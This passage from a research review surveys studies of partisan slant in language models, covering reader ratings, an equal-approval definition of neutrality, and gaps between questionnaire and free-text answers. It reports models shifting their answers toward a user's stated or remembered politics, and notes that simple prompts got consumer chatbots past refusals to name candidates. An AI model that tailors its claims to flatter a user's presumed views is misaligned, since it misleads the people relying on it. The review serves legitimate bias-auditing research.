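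The human answers came from readers of an online magazine, who may not be typical, but an auditor needs a human baseline, even an imperfect one, to tell whether a pattern is specific to the model or a convention of the genre. Greedy developers, for instance, are common villains in films written by people.

Roles in a plot are as easy to count as pronouns. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three models write 594 stories about everyday matters such as debt and online banking for "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person". Another model recorded who solved the main problem and who helped, without being told which request had produced the story. Requests for "a person" usually produced stories about younger adults. Older characters often got help from younger ones, who sometimes made decisions for them, even in warm and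 positive stories. A model could treat conservative or progressive characters in a similar way, making them likeable but always the ones who have to learn a lesson.

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) is the closest thing to a political audit of model-written stories. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, without giving it a topic. In the typical plot, someone returns to a small town and saves it by reviving its traditions and organising a community event. Whether this plot leans left or right depends on which elements a researcher codes. The love of tradition sounds conservative, but the threat is often a property developer or damage to nature, and the solution is collective action.

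The Palestinian and Israeli stories differed in more directly political ways. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men. The opponents in the Israeli stories are vague, such as "masked individuals" or a developer, and never Hamas. This could make Israel look like the aggressor. But the Israeli stories also leave out the occupation and present the conflict as one that friendly neighbours can overcome, which could favour Israel. Rettberg and Wigers relied on close reading here and did not count how many stories named an opponent.

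An audit for partisan slant could combine these methods by asking models for stories about "a person", "a conservative" and "a progressive" in the same everyday situations, coding who causes and who solves the trouble, and collecting stories written by people for the same prompts. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists 200 plot, character, setting and style choices that could help with the coding, although none of them measures partisanship.

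## Slant as readers judge it

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from software or model judges, and ordinary readers may not see the same slant. Two large US studies tested this by asking readers to judge answers themselves. In one, readers said which way an answer leaned, and in the other, people on opposite sides of an issue said whether they approved of the answer.

### Head-to-head judgements

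The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released the first study in May 2025. They put questions on 30 topics, such as school vouchers, gun control and tariffs, to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names, making 18 judgements each and 180,126 in total. The Washington Post later borrowed the researchers' questions.

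Grimmer described the questions in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Participants said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then said which way the bias leaned. Comparing two answers is easier than rating one on a numerical scale, because people disagree about what a seven out of ten means.

To turn such judgements into a slant score, the researchers averaged them. The simplest coding gives an answer −1 when a reader thinks it favours the Democrats, +1 when a reader thinks it favours the Republicans, and 0 when a reader sees no slant. If $n_D$, $n_R$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of each judgement, then

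$$\text{perceived slant}=\frac{n_R-n_D}{n_D+n_R+n_0}$$

If 30 of 100 readers see a Democratic slant, 13 see a Republican one and 57 see none, the score is (13 − 30)/100 = −0.17. The score would be the same if 17 saw a Democratic slant and 83 saw none. Opposite judgements cancel out, so it helps to also know the share of readers who saw any slant.

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, which is far from extreme on the coding above, but its slant was very consistent across topics. Readers thought it leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and saw no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Readers saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican one on three and none on 21. Each combination of model and topic received only about 250 judgements, so "no slant" probably means a slant too small to distinguish from chance.

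### How far Democrats agreed

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven of the eight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so the counts by party presumably include some very small slants.

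The study's best evidence of a leftward slant is that Democrats reported one too, though a milder one than Republicans did. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If that effect alone explained the ratings, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right.

Hall's team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, readers rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, but Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three of the five models. Grok was now rated the most left-leaning. In several of the 2026 tests in earlier sections, newer versions of Grok were to the right of their rivals. The tests differ too much to show how far Grok itself moved, but a rating of one version is a poor guide to the slant of the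 next.

### What a neutral prompt changed

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the resulting answers less biased, more trustworthy and higher in quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because executions give people no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A Google model gave a more neutral answer, which included strong arguments for both sides and noted that US states remain divided.

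That improves the content, but neutral answers were also more likely to include words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", so readers may have reacted to the vocabulary as well as the arguments. Researchers could test this by adding such words to a one-sided answer, leaving its arguments unchanged, and asking new readers to judge it.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own side. Hall takes this as evidence that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. However, the same people judged both slant and quality, so some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

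### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues define neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides. They also require that approval to be as high as possible, because a refusal could otherwise count as neutral by displeasing both sides equally.

Let $x$ be a request and $y$ a possible answer. The two sides' approval scores, $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$, run from 0 to 1. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

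$$y_x^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\left|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\right|$$

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. If the frontier has no breaks and each side approves of some answers on it more than the other side does, the two sides' approval is equal at exactly one point. Moving along the frontier always lowers one side's approval and raises the other's, so the two scores can be equal only once.

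They chose this definition partly because neutrality in conflict mediation serves to keep the trust of both sides, and they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than one for each camp. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would have reason to want equal approval.

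The definition can give odd results when the frontier is steep. Suppose one answer gets 0.61 from both sides, and another gets 0.60 from the first side and 0.80 from the second. The definition ranks the first answer higher, although the second gets only 0.01 less from one side and 0.19 more from the other. If the purpose is broad trust, the second answer seems better.

Equal approval also treats the sides alike when one has far more power, and critics of formal equality argue that this preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They concede that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

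Somebody also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by how many people hold each view. If an answer has room for $k$ positions and the population is $n$ people, the answer would represent any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people. An answer with room for four positions would therefore include a view shared by a quarter of the population, even if the developer thought the arguments for it were weak.

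### Which answers both sides approved of

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans and adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five of the eight were default answers from different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a "balanced" one that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

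Each of the 7,434 US participants stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They grouped participants by their position on the issue rather than by party, because most held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

An approval score of 0.5 means readers on average neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement of approval, and 0.75 means they agreed. The last column shows how often each kind of answer came closest of the eight to maximum equal approval.

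| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Closest to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 | 0% |
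| GPT 5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 60% |

Liberals approved of every default answer more than conservatives did, except for Grok's, where the difference was negligible. The gap for GPT's default was 0.12, a little over two fifths of the gap for an answer that argued only the liberal side. For Claude's default, the proportion was about a fifth. All these models now have successors, whose gaps may differ in size.

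Grok's gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but both liberals and conservatives liked its answers less. Grok's answers were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers. They also leaned in different directions on different issues, which the small overall gap doesn't show. Liberals preferred Grok's answers on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

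The other models' slant also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, conservatives liked most of the default answers more than liberals did. But only about 93 liberals and 93 conservatives rated each kind of answer on a given issue. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap on one issue has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so the smaller reversals could be due to chance.

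For every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of answers that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who object to hearing the other side at all.

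Participants were also rating answers to questions that someone else had asked, and people who typed the questions themselves might have rated the answers differently. One prompt was about whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour for speaking Spanish, and some readers may have disliked any polite reply to it. This could partly explain why answers to charged prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

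### What readers complained about

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. Only 8% of the answers got very low ratings (7% of default answers, 14% of one-sided ones and 4% of balanced ones). A small OpenAI model sorted the comments on these answers by complaint, and one comment could contain several complaints.

| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
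| Presents only one side | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplifies the issue | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignores the user's view or situation | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Gives generic talking points | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Is unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Treats unequal positions as equal | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Although every balanced answer gave the sides equal space, 45% of the complaints about these answers included one-sidedness. The hostile media effect may explain some of this. GPT may also have chosen weaker arguments for one side, which equal length would not fix. Such complaints came from only about 2% of the people who read balanced answers.

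Some readers didn't want balance. One responded to a balanced answer by writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Another complaint was about a specific phrase in Claude's default answer on birthright citizenship, which called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". A developer can change a phrase like that, but rewording won't satisfy a reader who thinks the other side should not appear.

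### Accurate statements that look partisan

Readers can see slant in a statement just because it helps one side. If a model accurately reports that a policy failed, the policy's supporters may call the answer biased, and training the model on their ratings would teach it to leave out the failure. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that readers may not see factually correct answers as neutral and may see wrong ones as neutral.

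Readers might mistake plain facts for bias, but both teams reduced this risk by asking mainly about values. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall argue that this mistake is unlikely in their study because facts cannot settle most of their topics and readers of all parties saw the slant. Stray and colleagues asked, for example, whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

This defence works well for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. It is weaker for tariffs or a $15 minimum wage, because arguments about them depend heavily on who pays and how many jobs are lost. Stray and colleagues themselves say that facts and values are deeply entangled, so choosing questions about values cannot remove factual disputes from the answers.

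Stray and colleagues also offer a more ambitious reply, which they present as an untested hypothesis. They suggest that an answer has to be fairly accurate to win approval from both sides, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. That may work when readers recognise the error, but it won't work if both sides believe the same falsehood, or if neither knows about an important study that the answer omitted.

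A fair answer may move readers towards one side if that side has better arguments. Requiring answers to change nobody's mind would not be a better standard, because they would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's views, as Stray and colleagues point out.

### Slant that readers miss and vagueness that they reward

People can often recognise deliberate slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants used fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right, and most correctly perceived the lean. They also felt further from chatbots that opposed their politics, but the ratings overlapped considerably. In randomly chosen pairs of ratings, the opposing chatbot was rated further away only 29 percentage points more often than it was rated closer.

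Slant spread over many answers is harder to notice because each reader sees only a few of them. Having readers compare two answers to the same question doesn't solve this, because both answers may omit the same argument. It also can't reveal slant that is visible only when a text written for one side is compared with a text written for the opposing side.

Readers may also prefer vague answers because they contain little to object to. Hall describes a case from February 2024 in which someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it replied that each individual should decide. The answer favours neither US party, but it is absurd, and Google soon fixed it. Hall argues that developers need separate tests of accuracy and of whether a model can tell a settled factual question from a dispute about values.

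The Pareto condition partly guards against vagueness, because an evasive answer fails if both sides prefer another one. Readers complained about generic talking points, which suggests that they do mark down empty text. But they praised the evidence in only 3% of the balanced answers they liked, compared with 10% of the default answers they liked. The balanced answers had to fit an opening, two arguments and a conclusion into 150 words, which left little room for evidence. Longer answers might get equal approval without losing as much detail.

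### How a warning changes what people perceive

Ratings also depend on what readers already believe about the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds in a short conversation.

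Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group got no warning, and another got a general warning that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training material was skewed against their own party. The fourth read this too, but also read facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the opposing party and saw a photo of him with one of its politicians. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. All these facts were true, so accurate information could make the same company look biased in either direction.

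In the February 2026 preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, people rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Without a warning, agreement fell by 1.20 points on average. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings made the model 23% and 28% less persuasive. The general warning had almost no effect, at 0.03 points. Apparently, the claim that the model was biased against their own party affected people more than the idea that AI makes mistakes.

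Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the longer warning. People who received that warning wrote and argued more during the conversation, and afterwards they trusted AI chatbots slightly less.

Both partisan warnings made people more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, even though the model had the same instructions in every group. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this. After the partisan warnings, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

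This suggests that a slant rating reflects the reader's expectations as well as the text. The experiment asked about ChatGPT in general, so it doesn't show how much a warning would change the rating of a particular answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names, which keeps beliefs about particular companies from affecting the ratings, but not the belief that AI as a whole is "woke". That belief could explain part of the difference between Republican and Democratic ratings.

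A general suspicion of AI should affect readers' ratings of all models about equally, so comparing models is safer than treating a score of zero as proof of neutrality or comparing scores from different years. Political attacks on AI could make the same text seem more slanted than before. Researchers could check for this by including the same few answers in every survey, some labelled as human writing, and measuring how much the ratings of those answers change.

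## Neutral answers to direct questions and slanted text from the same models

Chatbots usually decline to say whom to vote for, but many people suspect that the same chatbots favour one side when they write an essay or explain a policy. If they are right, audits that rely on direct questions miss the slant that matters most. A model might also do the opposite, leaning left on a questionnaire where it has to pick an answer but writing balanced text when it has room for both sides. Researchers have found evidence of both patterns.

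### What models did when they did not have to choose

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but it is still a main reason many researchers distrust political questionnaires. It reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four answer options, none of them neutral. Ten of those studies had told the models to pick one of the four.

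When the researchers left out that instruction, all ten models often did not pick an option. A version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, for 75.8% of the statements, and four models never did. The researchers then read 100 of the answers in which a model had not picked an option. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. In 63 it argued for both sides, and in 22 for only one. In at least 17 answers, therefore, the model must have both disclaimed any opinion and argued for only one side.

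The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and the reverse never happened for either model. On economic statements, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's were from left to right.

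The models' free-text answers may look further right than their questionnaire answers only because the models disagreed more in free text, whatever the statement said. Both models scored left of centre on the economic scale, so they had probably agreed with more left-wing statements than right-wing ones, and disagreeing more often would tend to move their scores to the right. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so the experiment compared two kinds of forced answer and doesn't show what the models would have written if they could have stayed neutral.

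### No voting advice, but a small tilt

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), an audit by researchers at Princeton, looked for slant in answers that ChatGPT gave to real users. The researchers recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the midterms. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on, which lets ChatGPT draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

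Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. They flagged an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the researchers think the tilt came from what the answers emphasised.

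The tilt is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Few readers would notice it in one answer, but it could matter if it recurs in every political conversation someone has. Some answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

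The design isolates the effect of memory. A lean present with memory both on and off would cancel out, so the 0.10 doesn't measure ChatGPT's overall slant.

About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users, with the questions in the past tense. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT now named a better match, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers, and that memory made no substantial difference to these suggestions. The tilt towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). ChatGPT may be less cautious once the vote is over. But it had also stopped citing the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built in before the election, so a product change could also explain the difference. All these results are preliminary.

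A model can also drop its neutrality when the prompt changes in a way that has little to do with the question. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, asked models to choose between two positions on issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery and 37.8% on legal abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Claude's refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even if they were equally divided between the sides.

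Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse prompts about its political views. Adding arguments may have made the prompt look less like an opinion poll and more like a request to judge which case was stronger. Claude Opus 4 is an old model, but refusal rates for other models may also be misleading. Chatbots that search the web routinely add other people's arguments to the prompt, so a model that refuses a bare question may not refuse in ordinary use.

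A product and the model behind it can differ even more. Through the companies' developer interfaces, the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms, with the instruction "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question, although the study's leader, Tapan Parikh, said simple prompts could get past the refusals and produced largely the same picks.

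OpenAI objected that most people use the app, which doesn't tell them how to vote. That is a fair objection to using the 97% to describe what users see. But Parikh also found that ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Searches like these could affect an answer even if it doesn't recommend a candidate.

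### Balanced text from a model with partisan structure inside

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite gap. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with the Instruct version, which had gone through post-training. Both continued 84 opening phrases, such as "Abortion access in America should be".

The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued the abortion prompt with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against. Tam reports that the Instruct model wrote neutrally on all 84 prompts.

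Tam also looked inside the model with a probe, a simple program that tries to read one property of a text from the model's internal numbers. As Llama processes a text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe used the lists that layer 18 of the Instruct model produced for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It learned a weight for each number so that the weighted sum would separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones:

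$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{4096} h_k\,w_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the model's $k$-th number and $w_k$ is its weight. A positive $s$ means the text resembles a Republican tweet, and a negative $s$ means it resembles a Democratic one. If you picked one tweet from each party at random, the Republican one would get the higher score about 93.5% of the time. So after post-training, the model still contains the information needed to tell the parties apart.

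On the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. Nearly all the Instruct scores were on the Republican (positive) side, even though the texts were balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to the average congressional tweet, which the method adds to every score, and part of the rest to a formal style with numbered points that was more common in Republican tweets. A positive probe score therefore does not necessarily reflect a political position.

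Tam tested whether the partisan information still affected the text by adding numbers associated with partisan rhetoric to layer 18 while the models were writing. With numbers linked to attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing what they were for. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan structure from the output but doesn't remove it. In earlier work, however, pushing the Instruct model along the probe's whole direction did produce partisan text, so the disconnection is incomplete, which is why Tam calls the neutrality a mask.

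The experiment on the text is convincing for this model, but the comparison of internal scores is weaker evidence. The probe was trained on the Instruct model, and Tam warns that its scores for the base model may not reflect partisanship. The range may also be narrower partly because the Instruct model handles all short prompts similarly.

Tam suggests that the left lean in questionnaire studies may come from the format, because a model that must agree or disagree cannot say that both sides have a point. But Tam didn't give this model a questionnaire, so the study doesn't show whether it would lean left when forced to choose. The balance Tam found also evidently depends on the prompts, which had the model finish sentences about abortion. When the same Llama model wrote essays on request in IssueBench, it took one side by default on many issues, as did the other nine models tested.

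### Which way the gap runs

Chalkidis's experiment on prompt wording allows a more direct comparison, because he asked the same model for both opinions and writing on the same topics and had the same three judges assess the answers. The table shows how far GPT 5.4 mini's average answer was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the prompts favoured neither side.

| Topic | Templates: opinion | Templates: writing | Imitated messages: opinion | Imitated messages: writing |
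|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.03 | 1.56 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Israel and Palestine | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1.16 | 1.36 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| US and Israeli strikes on Iran | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With template prompts, the model's writing was further from neutral than its opinions on four of the five topics, which is the gap people suspect. With prompts that imitated real users' messages, its opinions were further from neutral on climate change and Ukraine, and there was almost no lean anywhere else. The direction of the gap depended on how Chalkidis constructed the prompts. He reports similar results for Grok 4.3.

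The model answered every request in this comparison in free text, so the results don't show how it would answer forced-choice questions. Opinion requests are also hard to define. When human annotators labelled real users' messages, their agreement with the intended category was almost perfect for writing requests (a kappa of 0.97) but only 0.27 for opinion requests, which they often took for requests for information.

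*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free text across ten models and ten topics. For the seven open models, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. A model's multiple-choice score is therefore some guide to its free text, but an unreliable one on any particular issue.

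Part of the mismatch must be scoring error. When people rated a sample of the free texts, their ratings fell on the same side as the model judges' only 80.5% of the time. The 70.6% agreement across the two formats therefore understates how consistent the models are.

These results show that testing a model with direct questions can lead to wrong conclusions about the slant in text it writes, and vice versa. They don't support a general rule that models answer questions neutrally but write slanted text.

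### Three explanations and what each predicts

The gap could arise because post-training makes models neutral only when a request looks political, because forced-choice questions produce a lean that is absent from free text, or because models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. The table shows what to expect if only one of these explanations were true.

| Explanation | Free text on an openly political topic | Free text where the politics is incidental | The same request from a stated conservative |
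|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality only where a request looks political | Balanced | Slanted | Little change |
| Forced choice creates the lean | Balanced | Balanced | Little change |
| Adaptation to the asker | Leans towards the apparent asker | Leans towards the apparent asker | Moves right |

Claude's disappearing refusals fit the idea that neutrality depends on how political a request looks. The contrast between Convovo's results and the consumer apps also fits, though the companies' system prompts may explain it instead of post-training. The one-sided essays in IssueBench fit less well, because an essay on the death penalty is plainly political. A defender of the idea could reply that models learn to be neutral when asked for their opinion but not when given a task, which is plausible but changes the prediction. Testing the original idea requires requests that don't look political, such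 as a story about a bakery, and hardly anyone has measured partisan slant in those.

Forced-choice questionnaires can make a slight lean look large. If a model rates the Democrat very slightly higher in every race and always names the candidate it rates higher, it will choose Democrats 100% of the time. A reader might think the model was strongly partisan, even though its free-text comparison of the same candidates could be close to balanced.

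However, forcing a choice doesn't explain the direction of the lean. A model with no lean would choose each party about equally often. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 received the same forced-choice question and leaned in opposite directions, so the difference must come from the models or from what they found when they searched. In Barmettler's Swiss study, models that agreed most with the left on a questionnaire were closer to the centre on yes-or-no referendums, which were also forced choices. Barmettler also found that a model's questionnaire position didn't predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referendums, though with only eight models the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

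Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the statements in the Political Compass Test and found that 36 express a right-wing view and only 20 express a left-wing one. A model that tends to agree with statements would therefore score slightly to the right. All six models they tested scored on the left, which is further evidence that the format is not the whole explanation.

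### Adapting to the person who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel think questionnaire scores depend partly on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They sometimes put a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They then checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans in the original surveys.

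| Who is asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence about the user moved every model from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. When the researchers measured how far the answers moved along each question's scale, the shift for a conservative was eight times as large as for a progressive.

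The researchers argue that the models already treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer, so telling them that the questioner is a progressive has little further effect. To check this, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear on 30 of the questions. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. When asked who the anonymous questioner probably was, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies.

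The large shift for conservatives is well supported, but the explanation of the starting point is less so. A model that begins at 70–77% can move only 23 to 30 points further towards the Democrats. The progressive sentence moved the models 10 to 17 points in that direction, while the conservative sentence moved them 28 to 62 of the 70 to 77 points available in the other. As a share of the room available, the two effects are not very different.

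Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative (r = 0.80). They take this as a sign of adaptation rather than a fixed ideology. But a shift is the new score minus the old one, so models that start further left would show larger shifts even if every model ended at the same score. The correlation is also based on only six models.

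A smaller experiment in the same paper casts doubt on this explanation. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an imagined academic, the lean should shrink when someone else asks. But when the user was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved to the right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. A student with civics homework made no real difference. The models more likely have a left-leaning default on these questions that changes easily when a user states a different view.

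The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for part of the shift. They used only multiple-choice questions, so their study can't show whether free text shifts the same way.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested free text. They use the term "ideological mimicry" for shifts towards the political position that a prompt suggests. Some of their paired questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others contained an assumption that favoured one side, such as that immigrants put pressure on public services or that they contribute to economic growth. In a third test, they added a short description of the user.

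Contested terms moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and assumptions moved it by 1.14 points. Every model showed both effects in multiple-choice answers and in free text. The terms usually had a larger effect on multiple-choice answers, while the assumptions had a larger effect on free text. The result for contested terms is better evidence of mimicry, because an answer may legitimately respond to an assumption in the question. However, the terms are not perfect synonyms.

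When only the terms changed, the seven open models switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The three commercial models switched in 7.3% and 1.2%, respectively. Free text was therefore more stable than multiple choice, although the 9.8% figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model was the judge.

Describing the user as liberal or conservative shifted answers in the expected direction for every model with enough usable answers. The average answers under the two descriptions differed by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the user was described as conservative.

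These descriptions stated the user's politics outright. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT had only its memory of earlier conversations, and the tilt was less than a tenth of a point. The two scales are not comparable, but the results suggest that models adapt much more to a stated identity than to what they pick up in normal use.

The studies also differ in which direction models adapted more. On the Pew questions, models moved further for conservatives. In Chalkidis's opinion and information requests, GPT 5.4 mini moved 0.78 to 1.62 points for users who wanted more open immigration and stayed close to neutral for users who wanted restrictions. The different starting points may explain this. Models were already on the left on the Pew questions and had little room to move further left, while GPT 5.4 mini started at neutral with Chalkidis's imitated messages and could have moved either way. If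 other models also move mainly to the left from a neutral start, they could write balanced default text and still agree more with progressive users than with conservative ones.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would use the same model, issues and scorer in both formats. For each issue, a researcher could ask for a forced choice, a choice that includes a neutral option, an opinion in free text, an essay, and a story in which the issue only affects the plot. Each request would need several natural wordings, since Chalkidis's templates changed the result so much, and each wording would need to be tested with a user who states no political views, one who claims to be conservative and one who claims to be progressive.

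Essays need a judge, unlike multiple-choice answers, which makes it harder to use the same scorer for both. Judges could read each text and pick the multiple-choice option it supports. To check the judges, the researcher could rewrite some of the multiple-choice answers as ordinary sentences, mix them with the essays and see whether the judges pick the original options. People from both parties should also score a sample.

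For an apparent asker $a$, let $Q_a$ be the model's average score on the forced-choice questions and $T_a$ its average score in free text. The gap is

$$G_a = T_a - Q_a$$

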